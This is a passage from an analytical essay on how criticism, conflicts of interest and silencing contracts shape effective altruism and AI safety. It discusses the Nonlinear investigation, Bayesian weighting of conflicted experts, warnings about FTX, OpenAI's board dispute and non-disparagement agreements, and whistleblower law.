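Criticism can also be wrong, and EA had a painful example in 2023. The case was about how Nonlinear, a small EA organisation, had treated two members of staff. Although it did not concern ties to AI companies, it left an unusually detailed public record of what can happen when members of a community investigate each other.

In mid-2022 two former Nonlinear employees, known by the pseudonyms Alice and Chloe, began telling people in EA about their bad experiences there. Ben Pace, who managed an office for Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, heard the reports when two of Nonlinear's founders visited in March 2023. According to Pace's *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* (2023), he first wanted to post a one-paragraph warning for people who used the office. The person who had raised the concerns advised against it, fearing reprisals against the former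 employees. Alice and Chloe also expected a weak accusation to leave them worse off, since people would dismiss it and Nonlinear might retaliate. So Pace set out to build a stronger case.

He published it that September. He reported that Alice and Chloe had lived and travelled with the founders on very little cash, had become dependent on them for money and company, and were afraid to speak about it. He warned that Nonlinear was likely to "chew up and spit out" other young effective altruists if it hired more.

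Nonlinear replied in December with a long post and an appendix of about 200 pages. It said it had given Chloe a written contract and had covered her travel and living costs on top of a $1,000 monthly stipend, a package it valued at about $70,000. It denied isolating either employee and said Chloe's boyfriend had stayed with them for two of her five months. It also attacked the former employees' credibility at length, especially Alice's.

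A week later a law student and amateur investigator with no stake in the quarrel criticised Pace's methods. TracingWoodgrains (2023), in *Effective Aspersions*, listed claims that Pace could have corrected by checking with Nonlinear:

- Pace thought Nonlinear had employed about seven people. It had employed 21.
- He wrote that nobody in the house would fetch vegan food for Alice when she was ill. The founders had fetched some, and there was more in the house.
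- He described a request to carry "illegal drugs" across a border. According to Nonlinear, it had asked for medicine from a pharmacy.

Most of the disputed events had happened in front of only five people. Pace interviewed two of them extensively, but he gave the other three less than a week's notice that he planned to publish and discussed the accusations with them in a single three-hour call. They asked for another week to collect evidence. Lightcone refused, and they threatened to sue. Two hours before publication, an outsider who had seen the draft sent records as evidence against one of its claims, and Lightcone decided it was too late to change the text.

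Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, defended the decision. He thought the standards TracingWoodgrains wanted would have made it impossible to publish at all, and that a week's delay would have used up about 40 hours of productive work. The two of them wrote a neutral description of the case, and TracingWoodgrains put it to three journalists, two of whom employed TracingWoodgrains. One would have delayed. Another thought it depended on whether the accused could quickly produce evidence. The third warned against promising sources a publication date, which Pace had done.

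Jeff Kaufman, a forum user who took no position on whether Nonlinear had mistreated anyone, also concluded that Pace should have waited, because he had learned of new errors right up to publication and should have expected to find more. Kaufman suggested agreeing a firm deadline with the accused and leading with the accusations that no one could dispute. He thought this would have served Pace's aims better, since the competing posts had left most readers unsure what to think.

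Checking a post with its subjects can take little effort when the claims are short. In *Elizabeth's quick takes*, Elizabeth described making 14 contacts before publishing a post that mentioned many people and organisations. Ten had replied by the start of the next day, and the process made one person more anxious. But none of them had more than a few paragraphs to check, whereas Nonlinear had a long list of serious accusations to answer, and Pace's sources were afraid of Nonlinear.

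Pace spent about 320 hours on the affair, and Habryka estimated that Lightcone's staff spent around 1,000 in total, roughly half a year of full-time work for one person. Pace thought he had worked on it for "far too long" and did not plan to do another investigation. He was worried about AI causing human extinction and wanted to return to work that might help prevent it. He estimated that someone would have to pay Lightcone about $800,000 a year to make it worth having one person do such investigations full-time.

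Alice and Chloe had to relive experiences they found very painful, and then watched their former employer publicly attack their character. Nonlinear's founders lost invitations and described a year and a half of fear and sleepless nights.

Much of that year and a half came before Pace published anything. The former employees had taken their complaints to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences, and had asked it not to tell Nonlinear about them. CEA stopped inviting Nonlinear to present at conferences. The accusations therefore harmed Nonlinear even while they were private, and it had no proper chance to answer them.

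CEA's Community Health team, which handles such complaints, rarely publishes what it finds. One of its managers, commenting under *Closing notes on Nonlinear investigation*, said a main reason was the time that publishing takes. Handling complaints privately takes less time and spares people a public fight, but outsiders can't check the findings, and the accused are sometimes left uninformed.

TracingWoodgrains blamed readers even more than Pace. Pace had stated at the top of his post that he had gone looking for negative information, and many readers took this as a sign of his honesty rather than a reason to discount what followed. Such a disclosure may therefore do little to limit the damage from a mistaken accusation, and Nonlinear's full reply came three months after the post.

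Critics can often confirm a marriage, a grant or a board seat in an afternoon. An accusation that such a tie changed someone's decision is much closer to the Nonlinear case, because it concerns private motives and conversations that few people witnessed. Critics who make that accusation need to hear the other side before they publish.

### Testimony and missing numbers

The evidence that criticism takes up time is fairly good, since Pace and Habryka could at least estimate their hours. The evidence about morale is almost all testimony. Elmore described her own experience and what she had seen in her communities. Sapphire agreed, also from experience. Buonanno named people and organisations that had withdrawn or become more guarded, but he usually said that criticism was only part of the reason.

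There does not seem to be a survey of how many people left AI safety or dropped a project because of criticism, and nobody in the discussion cited one. One commenter said that anyone who wants to increase or reduce criticism should first measure how much there is and how much it discourages people, but admitted that this would be very hard.

Testimony on the forum could overstate or understate the harm criticism does. People who dislike criticism can complain about it there, while people who shrugged it off have little reason to post. But people who left the field because of criticism have probably stopped reading the forum, and a survey of current members would miss them too. Researchers would need to find people who had left and ask what they had been working on, what made them stop, and whether anyone else took over the work.

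## Should a speaker's interests count against the argument?

Suppose a critic finds a flaw in a company's safety plan and adds that the plan's author owns shares in the company. Some people would object to the remark about the shares because they think readers should debate the plan without bringing in its author's motives. Others think the shares are evidence about how much to trust what the author says.

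Logic textbooks warn against the "circumstantial ad hominem", which means rejecting a position because the person who holds it stands to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose own studies show that their factories' pollution is within the law. The studies could be sound even if people reject them as self-serving.

Palomar College's teaching page *Ad Hominem* takes a stricter view. It accepts that we should guard against conflicts of interest in decision-makers, but says that "arguments are not decisions". The reader decides whether to accept an argument, so only the reader's own conflicts matter.

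This is right if the reader can check the whole argument. In AI safety, readers often can't.

### Arguments and testimony

Someone who gives testimony wants the listener to accept a claim on their say-so. The philosopher Gary Jason (2011) wrote in *Does Virtue Epistemology Provide a Better Account of the Ad Hominem Argument?* that in those cases "the person is the evidence". A jury can reasonably ask whether a witness is biased, and so can anyone who relies on an expert. But the questions have to bear on the testimony. For example, a lawyer may ask whether a witness had been drinking, but not about the witness's sexual orientation.

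Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, explained why a good argument can make the speaker's standing irrelevant. His example in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) is a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it is on, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and the sprinkler "screens off" the night because learning that it is also night doesn't change that estimate.

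Similarly, true claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and good arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist. But a listener who has the full argument, and can follow it, no longer needs the sign:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The same reasoning applies to conflicts of interest. Owning shares makes an expert's belief a less reliable sign of whether a claim is true, but this doesn't matter to someone who isn't relying on that belief.

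Yudkowsky admitted that nobody can do entirely without authority. An expert is more likely to know of counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument may take decades of experience. The economist Robin Hanson commented that people rarely give a full technical case, and the arguments they present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Another reader added in 2024 that popular cranks often beat experts in debates, partly because audiences wrongly think they can follow the technical arguments.

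An author's interests matter for the parts of a safety report that readers have to take on trust, but not for the parts they can check. A computer-checked mathematical proof requires almost no trust in its author, whereas readers must rely almost entirely on a company's word when it says its staff tried hard to make an unreleased model misbehave and failed. Most claims about AI safety fall somewhere in between.

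### How much to discount

Suppose a listener thinks a safety plan is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and asks an expert. An expert with no conflict of interest calls a plan safe 95% of the time if it is safe and 20% of the time if it is not. An expert with a conflict also calls safe plans safe 95% of the time, but does the same for 60% of unsafe ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the chance that the plan is safe once the expert has called it safe:

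- No conflict: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%
- Conflict: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%

A listener who isn't told about the conflict will treat both experts as impartial and conclude either way that the plan is 83% likely to be safe. If she approves any plan she considers at least 75% likely to be safe, she will approve one she should have sent back.

Hidden conflicts can also reduce trust in honest experts. If the listener suspects that half of all experts have a conflict but can't tell which, she should end up about 70% confident whichever expert she asks, which is lower than if she knew the expert was impartial.

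The conflicted expert's approval is still some evidence, since it raises her estimate from 50% to 61%. A warning from the same expert would be much stronger evidence, lowering her estimate to about 11%. This is one reason to take notice when someone with Moskovitz's ties to Anthropic says the company should slow down.

These percentages are invented, and in practice it is hard to know how much a particular stake affects someone's judgement. The size of the discount also depends on what the listener already knows. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, worked through two cases with a similar model. In one, a listener with no prior view hears a tip to invest in a company, then learns that its source is unreliable. Her confidence falls from 99.5% to 75%. In the other, a patient hears from his doctor that he should stop smoking, which he already thought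 was probably good advice, then learns that the doctor smokes. His confidence falls only from 99.9% to 92%.

Oaksford and Hahn also tested whether people reason this way. They gave 32 psychology students short dialogues in which a character had heard someone make a claim, such as that Ford cars drive better. Another character then attacked that person's credibility, for example by saying he knew nothing about cars. The students rated how convinced the first character should be of the claim. When that character had strongly believed it, the average rating was 71 out of 100 without the attack and 52 with it.

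The model fitted the students' answers well, but this was a small study of everyday topics. It suggests that people discount unreliable speakers, but it does not show that they discount them by the right amount, and they may go too far. Audrey Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that bias, especially unconscious bias, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. A listener who hears about the expert's shares might therefore ignore the expert entirely instead of stopping at 61%. This is probably the best reason for leaving motives out of a debate, although it has to be weighed against the harm done when listeners trust conflicted experts too much.

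### True statements can mislead

A speaker with a stake can also mislead people without saying anything false. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but can choose which facts to mention.

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem of selective reporting with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time and is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and reports only that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. He pointed out that the chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

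The same true statement supports different conclusions depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips, whatever they showed, the chance that the coin favours heads is about 89% (odds of 8 to 1). But if the speaker reported every head and left out the tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance that the coin favours heads is about 6% (odds of 16 to 1 against).

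When an AI company publishes three reassuring test results, outsiders might be able to check each one, but they usually have to trust the company about how many tests it ran and why it published these three. So a conflict of interest can matter even when every published claim is checkable.

Yudkowsky also warned against using an opponent's selectivity as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. That selectivity gives someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side no further reason to believe it, and the facts the opponent cites still count as evidence. The warning matters most for people hearing about an issue for the first time from only one side.

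A reader called g, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, suggested comparing the case someone makes with the case they could be expected to make. Even when the evidence is balanced, a skilled advocate should be able to make a fairly good argument, so a weaker one should make the listener less confident in the conclusion. For example, a rich company with hundreds of researchers and a strong interest in releasing a model should be able to produce a good argument that the model is safe, and a weak argument would be a reason to doubt that it is.

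### Has money corrupted anyone?

This disagreement came up on the EA Forum in May 2026, when Abraham Rowe wrote in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026) that the expected influx of Anthropic money reminded him of the FTX era. He didn't think anyone at Anthropic was committing fraud, but he felt constant pressure to take a well-paid job close to power instead of starting the small charity he thought would do more good. He called not dealing with the corrupting influence of power one of EA's greatest failures.

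Nick Laing, who works in global health in Uganda, replied that people on the forum didn't like to put any weight on conflicts of interest, even when the person making an argument had a huge amount to gain. He said they would say "just argue the object point", meaning the claim itself, and that this had disturbed him possibly more than anything else about the forum since he joined. Another user, Dan Pandori, asked for specific examples and said that people in the community constantly discussed how safety researchers drift into building more powerful AI. A third, Tristan Katz, thought any such reluctance might be a reaction to people on the political left who refuse to listen to someone because of the groups that person is associated with.

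Ben West doubted that money had changed many people. He thought Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had wanted to make a profit from the start. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that critics accuse of speeding up AI progress, seemed to him effective altruists with unusual views, not people corrupted by money. When someone mentioned Anthropic staff who train its models, some of them graduates of safety programmes, West replied that the few he knew had been inclined to think such work was fine. He asked for counterexamples.

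Caleb Parikh, who posts as calebp, thought West was asking for too much evidence. He argued that if money did corrupt clever people in this community, they would still seem thoughtful and have reasons that were hard to dismiss quickly. He said this would look much like what everyone could already see, but he did not claim that it had happened.

West didn't disagree, but thought this singled out corruption without evidence for doing so. The people he had heard express regret about such work usually said they had known they disagreed with their leaders but thought leaving would be even worse. He would rather give people a way to act once they realise a colleague is corrupt than help them detect corruption more accurately.

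Parikh's point seems right, but if both corrupted and uncorrupted people would offer good reasons, hearing good reasons is very little evidence either that a speaker is corrupted or that they aren't. Better evidence would come from comparing what people wrote before and after they had a stake, and checking whether their views changed more than those of similar people who never had one.

Anyone deciding how far to trust Anthropic's staff may not need to settle this. If West is right, people who thought the work was acceptable took the jobs and others stayed away. Outsiders could then learn very little from the fact that most staff think the work is acceptable, even if nobody had changed their mind for money.

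Laing agreed that people should still debate the substance of an argument, and asked only that they weight opinions from people with a conflict of interest "somewhat less heavily". One of his examples was Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic's February 2026 change to its safety policy. Laing found this defence less compelling than Karnofsky's usual arguments.

### What Karnofsky's marriage can show

Karnofsky has been open about his conflict of interest. In an interview quoted in *Who, in practice, pulls the EA-world fire alarm?*, he called himself "as conflict-of-interest-y as I can be" with Anthropic.

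A forum user once challenged Holden Karnofsky about the money and power his family might gain, arguing that money is power even for people who plan to give it away. Karnofsky replied, in *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*, that he hadn't meant to dismiss the conflict or deny that it was affecting his views. He was objecting to people who inferred from his marriage to Daniela Amodei that he must agree with Anthropic on some specific issue, or must approve of someone taking a job there. He said such inferences were unreliable and had been wrong in more than one case.

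Outsiders can't easily check those cases, and he has an interest in how people see the marriage. But his distinction is sound. In the Bayesian example, knowing about the conflict changes how much weight the listener should give the expert's approval, but the listener can't infer from it whether the expert approved. People should read what Karnofsky has written about a policy to find out what he thinks of it, and consider his marriage when deciding how much of it to take on trust.

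### Reading a conflicted source

Suppose an AI company's staff, who own shares in it, publish a report arguing that a new model is safe to release. If outsiders can repeat a test in the report, they should, and the shares don't matter to the result. If the report relies on the staff's judgement that they tested the model thoroughly enough, readers should discount that judgement and look for a second opinion.

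The second opinion should come from someone with different interests. Jason advises a politician who can't follow the science to hear from perhaps a dozen experts at institutions around the world, because averaging their views cancels out random errors and their variety helps rule out local bias. Asking a dozen shareholders in the same company wouldn't remove a bias they all have in common.

Readers should also ask what the report leaves out. They could ask how many tests the company ran, who chose them, and whether it promised, before seeing the results, to publish them.

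Critics have interests too. Elmore runs a group that says Coefficient Giving refused to fund it, so readers should give less weight to what she says about the funder's motives. They should still check any documents she produces.

Pointing out a speaker's interests doesn't answer the argument. David Hitchcock, in *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* (2006), defends pointing out bias as a warning to look more closely, but he agrees that treating bias as proof that a claim is false would be a mistake. A critic who only mentions the staff's shares has given readers a reason to examine the report but hasn't found anything wrong with it.

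In *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a critic guessed that Anthropic's employees had biased reasons for thinking the risk was low. But after years of arguing with them, the critic had found it harder than expected to make a decisive case, and so set out the technical disagreements in detail, hoping that someone from Anthropic would debate them.

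## How criticism is discouraged, and what followed at FTX and OpenAI

Nobody knows how much criticism stays private, and most of the evidence is testimony from people who eventually spoke up.

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper arguing that research on existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method. Cremer said they lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. About 20 people reviewed the paper, and it went through 28 versions before release. According to Cremer, some senior scholars tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. They warned in private that anyone who criticised EA's central figures might lose access to money from Open Philanthropy and similar sources. Cremer didn't know whether they were right. Many effective altruists thanked the pair privately, and some who agreed with the paper asked not to be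 named.

Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that he was sorry to hear this and offered to fund in-depth criticism of EA's ideas. In 2022 an EA criticism contest paid $120,000 in prizes for 31 of its 341 entries. But Cremer had also asked for structural changes, such as protection for whistleblowers and less reliance on a few rich donors, and she later said she had persuaded nobody to adopt them.

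Some critics were treated better. David Thorstad, a philosopher whose blog criticises EA's arguments, said effective altruists regularly invited him to speak and took criticism better than many other communities he belonged to, though criticising them had sometimes frightened him. Critics' experiences may differ partly because of what they criticise. A commenter under *I’m less approving of the EA community now* thought EA tolerated abstract criticism much better than concrete criticism, and expected a hostile reaction to anyone who accused a named person of a serious conflict of interest.

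Ozzie Gooen, who runs a small EA research group, wrote that funders still made him very nervous, even though he once worked in grantmaking and knows many of them personally. There are few funders and they tend to agree, so upsetting one can feel like a lifetime ban to someone who doesn't know them well. Friendship also discourages criticism. GiveWell's staff weren't friends with the charities they first evaluated, but anyone who might evaluate an AI safety group probably meets its staff at conferences. Gooen suspected that the people with the best criticisms mostly kept quiet, while the loudest critics had less to lose and often knew less.

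He also said that critics heavily outnumber leaders, who have little time to reply, and that a funder who criticises a small organisation in public looks like a bully. Funders therefore rarely say what they think is wrong with a project they decline to fund.

Before Open Philanthropy changed its name, Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that it was "slightly risky" for its grantees to criticise Anthropic. He thought it was fine for them to mix criticism with praise, but not to say that the company was harmful or should stop. He thought they could criticise OpenAI more freely because the funder had already fallen out with it. Habryka said he was speculating, and he has a stake, since his own organisation could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. He also thought the funder's concern for its reputation, and Moskovitz's support for the Democratic Party, distorted its grants more than its ties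 to Anthropic did. Another critic of the funder conceded that its caution had probably stopped some people from doing harm. Moskovitz has since publicly called for Anthropic to slow down, which may have made it safer for grantees to criticise the company.

There is good evidence that some people have this fear and censor themselves, but surveys don't provide a good estimate of how many. In Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results*, 398 people answered questions in the winter of 2023–24 about their satisfaction with EA and their trust in its organisations, but not about whether they held back criticism. The nearest figure is that 20% of those who explained their dissatisfaction gave leadership as a very important reason, a category that included poor accountability. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, has designed a survey with Coventry University on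 how company insiders raise concerns, which would come closer to measuring self-censorship.

### What EA leaders heard about Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017. Most of its early staff were effective altruists, and so were its first big investors. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that four Alameda executives confronted him in April 2018 with a document in which they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and lying. They offered to buy him out. He refused, and they resigned along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. He started the exchange FTX the following year.

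According to TIME's sources, people from Alameda warned MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who later ran FTX's Future Fund. At least three people cautioned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. The sources said the leaders played down the warnings or attributed them to ordinary start-up quarrels. Nobody who gave a warning claimed to have described a specific crime.

MacAskill (2024), in *Personal reflections on FTX*, remembered milder complaints. People had called Bankman-Fried reckless, uninterested in management and unwilling to settle for lower returns, and expected Alameda to fail. When Alameda and FTX made billions instead, many of them concluded they had been wrong or that he had matured. Some advised the Future Fund, accepted its grants or kept much of their savings on the exchange. One former employee thought saying anything harsher about him by then would have been "a tremendous failure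 to update".

A forum user called huw thought this proved nothing, because people who stayed on good terms with FTX also kept their access to its money. As far as outsiders could see, FTX's success was evidence against the early warnings, but many of the people weighing that evidence had a financial reason to welcome it. In less than nine months of 2022, the Future Fund gave more than $160 million to EA causes. About $33 million went to organisations connected to MacAskill, including $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

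Contracts don't seem to have kept Alameda's former staff quiet. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, one of them said that his severance agreement had no non-disparagement clause and that Bankman-Fried hadn't minded him telling recruits not to join. Others described social pressure. An early employee who never spoke up told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in EA discouraged critics, especially those who hoped to work at EA organisations. Another said Bankman-Fried had threatened to destroy them and told them that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over them.

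A few people had newer information, including a forum user called Jonas V, who had heard that FTX was spending recklessly and buying its own token to hold up the price. In November 2021 he estimated a 10% chance per year that FTX's customers would lose money, though he was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud. He told one person everything he knew, but when he checked later, that person had forgotten most of it.

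### What the inquiries found

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, with more than $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate what its own people had known. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charity had been aware of the fraud. Halperin (2023), writing for Mintz, added that three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues had testified at his trial that only the four of them knew. Effective Ventures published no further details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. It also paid back $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

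The finding addresses guilt but not whether leaders handled the warnings well. The Charity Commission, the British regulator, looked more narrowly at the charity's rules. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) reports that one trustee ran the FTX Foundation and another advised the Future Fund, so it was sometimes unclear which organisation they were acting for. Until October 2022, a month before the collapse, new trustees had no duty to disclose potential conflicts of interest. The Commission found no evidence that the two had acted against the charity's interests, but thought the lack of a process had put the charity at risk.

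Inside FTX, people had complained in much more detail. Cleary (2024), in *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner*, a review for the bankruptcy court, describes seven whistleblowers and settlements worth more than $25 million:

- One had worked at FTX's American arm for less than two months on a salary of $200,000 a year. FTX settled his allegations of market manipulation and insider trading for $1.8 million, then hired his lawyer's firm at more than $200,000 a month. The firm produced a single three-page memo.
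- A lawyer at Alameda questioned how it handled customers' money. Daniel Friedberg, FTX's top lawyer and its head of compliance, fired the lawyer, who received $2 million.
- An executive wrote to Bankman-Fried that the group was misleading regulators and investors. Friedberg suggested an apology to Bankman-Fried. The executive resigned and settled for more than $16 million.
- Another whistleblower alleged that FTX was mixing customers' funds with its own, which was close to the heart of the fraud.

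FTX's lawyers did not properly investigate the complaints. Bankman-Fried's father, a senior adviser to the group, helped to resolve them despite his obvious conflict of interest.

### Could critics have exposed the fraud?

Effective altruists probably couldn't have exposed the fraud at FTX by talking more openly about what they knew. They knew about Bankman-Fried's character and Alameda's poor accounts in 2018, but prosecutors date the fraud from 2019. Public allegations of wrongdoing didn't expose it either. In 2019 a lawyer sued FTX, accusing it of money laundering and market manipulation in a public complaint. FTX paid more than $3 million to settle the case and hire him, and kept growing.

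A leaked balance sheet finally brought FTX down. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that it showed much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTX's own token. A rival exchange announced that it would sell its holdings of the token, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX was bankrupt nine days after the report. Open scrutiny did expose FTX, but it took evidence that outsiders could check. A whistleblower with records of customers' funds might have exposed it much earlier.

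Limiting EA's dependence on FTX would have required much less. A charity that believed Jonas V's estimate of a 10% chance of trouble each year would have calculated a 27% chance within three years, and could have kept larger reserves or hired more slowly. Leaders who took the 2018 complaints seriously could have accepted grants without vouching for Bankman-Fried. When Elon Musk asked MacAskill in 2022 whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" That would have been harder to write if the complaints had been public.

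About six months before FTX collapsed, Abraham Rowe, whose essay on Anthropic's money came up earlier, drafted a forum post about the congressional campaign of Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist. A political group funded by Bankman-Fried had spent more than $10 million supporting Flynn. Rowe warned in the draft that EA was "one negative news article away" from ruining its reputation and that its values were slipping. Rowe never published the post and later regretted that.

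The part of the draft that Rowe has quoted is about reputation and values, so it is hard to see how it could have revealed a fraud. Publishing it might have encouraged others to speak or to rely less on the money. But he recalls that some people voiced such concerns at the time and that the excitement drowned them out, so one more post might have made little difference. Being wrong about Bankman-Fried had serious consequences. In Rethink Priorities' *FTX community response survey results*, 31% of respondents had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leaders.

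The former employee who replied to TIME drew a different lesson. He thought it was fragile to rely on people noticing warning signs, and wanted routine checks on donors even when no one had complained.

### The dispute over Helen Toner's paper

OpenAI's board had a duty to put the company's mission, that AI should benefit humanity, ahead of profit. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published a paper about how governments and companies show that they mean what they say about AI. One passage compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude, while OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had set off a race.

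Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to Toner that the paper could hurt the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. According to the New York Times, he told colleagues that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. He then tried to get her removed from the board. Toner later said Altman had lied to other directors to do this.

Altman had a reasonable point, since directors usually raise such concerns in private and regulators might have used the paper against OpenAI. But trying to remove Helen Toner from the board went much further than asking her to go to the board first, and the board existed to check him. If a director can lose her seat for writing that a competitor was more careful, other directors will learn to be cautious about criticising the company.

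On 17 November the board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it, but gave the public no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board. A law firm's review later attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than safety concerns, so the paper alone does not explain it.

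Court records have since shown how afraid some insiders were. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time and one of the directors who fired Altman, testified in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, and made it disappearing, because he thought Altman would find a way to suppress the discussion.

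This secrecy also weakened the criticism. Sutskever had taken much of the memo's evidence from one colleague, Mira Murati, and had not checked some of the stories with the people involved. He testified that he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters. When employees demanded reasons, the board then had little it was willing to show them. Ben Pace's investigation of Nonlinear had a similar weakness, also partly because his sources were afraid, so fear can make criticism less accurate as well as rarer.

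### Silence as the price of shares

OpenAI discouraged criticism in large part through contracts. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that the company asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, or lose the chance to sell it.

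Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. He said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. It isn't surprising that few others had refused when doing so put so much money at risk.

Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested equity. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, bearing his signature, that allowed OpenAI to take equity back. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares.

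Twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, raised the subject again in April 2025, when they asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, so the signed documents are better evidence than his opinion of Altman.

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. In mid-2024, Habryka publicly accused it of having agreements that people could not disclose. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had routinely put them in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. He said the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones against anyone raising safety concerns. If that date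 is right, Anthropic began removing them before Habryka's accusation but after the scandal at OpenAI.

These are among the clearest successes of open criticism in the field. A few people published specific claims that the companies could check in their own files, and both companies changed their terms within weeks, with little harm to their research.

Some employees were still afraid to criticise their companies openly after the clauses were removed. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and not to punish people who go public after other routes fail. Six of the signers were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

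### Two cases with bad endings

The FTX and OpenAI cases are well known because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often silence does harm. People rarely write about the rich donor whose former colleagues complained in private and who turned out to be honest. Suppose that two of 100 large donors are frauds, and that former colleagues complain about both frauds and 28 of the others. A complaint would then raise the chance that a donor is a fraud from 2% to about 7%. That justifies a closer look at the accounts, but a community that broke with every donor who drew a complaint would be wrong 14 times out of 15.

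These numbers are made up, and nobody has counted the real ones. The sample may also be biased in the other direction, because it leaves out problems that silence still hides.

The two cases show that money, friendship and contracts can each deter well-informed people from speaking out, including a director of the company concerned. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. FTX's customers lost their savings and OpenAI's board lost a struggle for control, but neither was a catastrophe, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have built safer models if people there had been more outspoken.

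### Whom the law protects

American law gives AI whistleblowers patchy protection. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation by default, although laws for particular industries and some state laws do. LawAI notes elsewhere that California's Labor Code protects employees who report violations of law to a government agency or within their company. This does not cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal, which matters because AI has few binding rules.

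California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger must rely on the older law, and neither law gives the same protection to someone who goes straight to a newspaper. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover a wider range of workers, including contractors, and would stop companies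 from making people sign these rights away.

The value of formal rights also depends on how companies handle complaints. In July 2025, Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German group that supports whistleblowers, joined a campaign asking frontier companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. *Call on AI companies* reports that only OpenAI had done so by then, after the outcry over its exit agreements, and that many insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. Some other companies have since published policies, but Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) considers whether the people who handle complaints can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without asking permission. A published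 policy without that independence would have achieved little at FTX, where Friedberg and Bankman-Fried's father dealt with complaints about Bankman-Fried's companies.

None of this helps a grantee. A nonprofit researcher who criticises Coefficient Giving or Anthropic is not their employee, and a funder that declines to renew a grant has usually broken no contract. It would be hard to write a law against withholding grants from critics, because funders need to be free to turn down weak projects and rarely have to give a reason. If Habryka is right that grantees take a slight risk when they criticise Anthropic, a funder could legally deny them a grant over the criticism, and they might never find out why.

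## The dispute over Anthropic and its evaluators, 2025–2026

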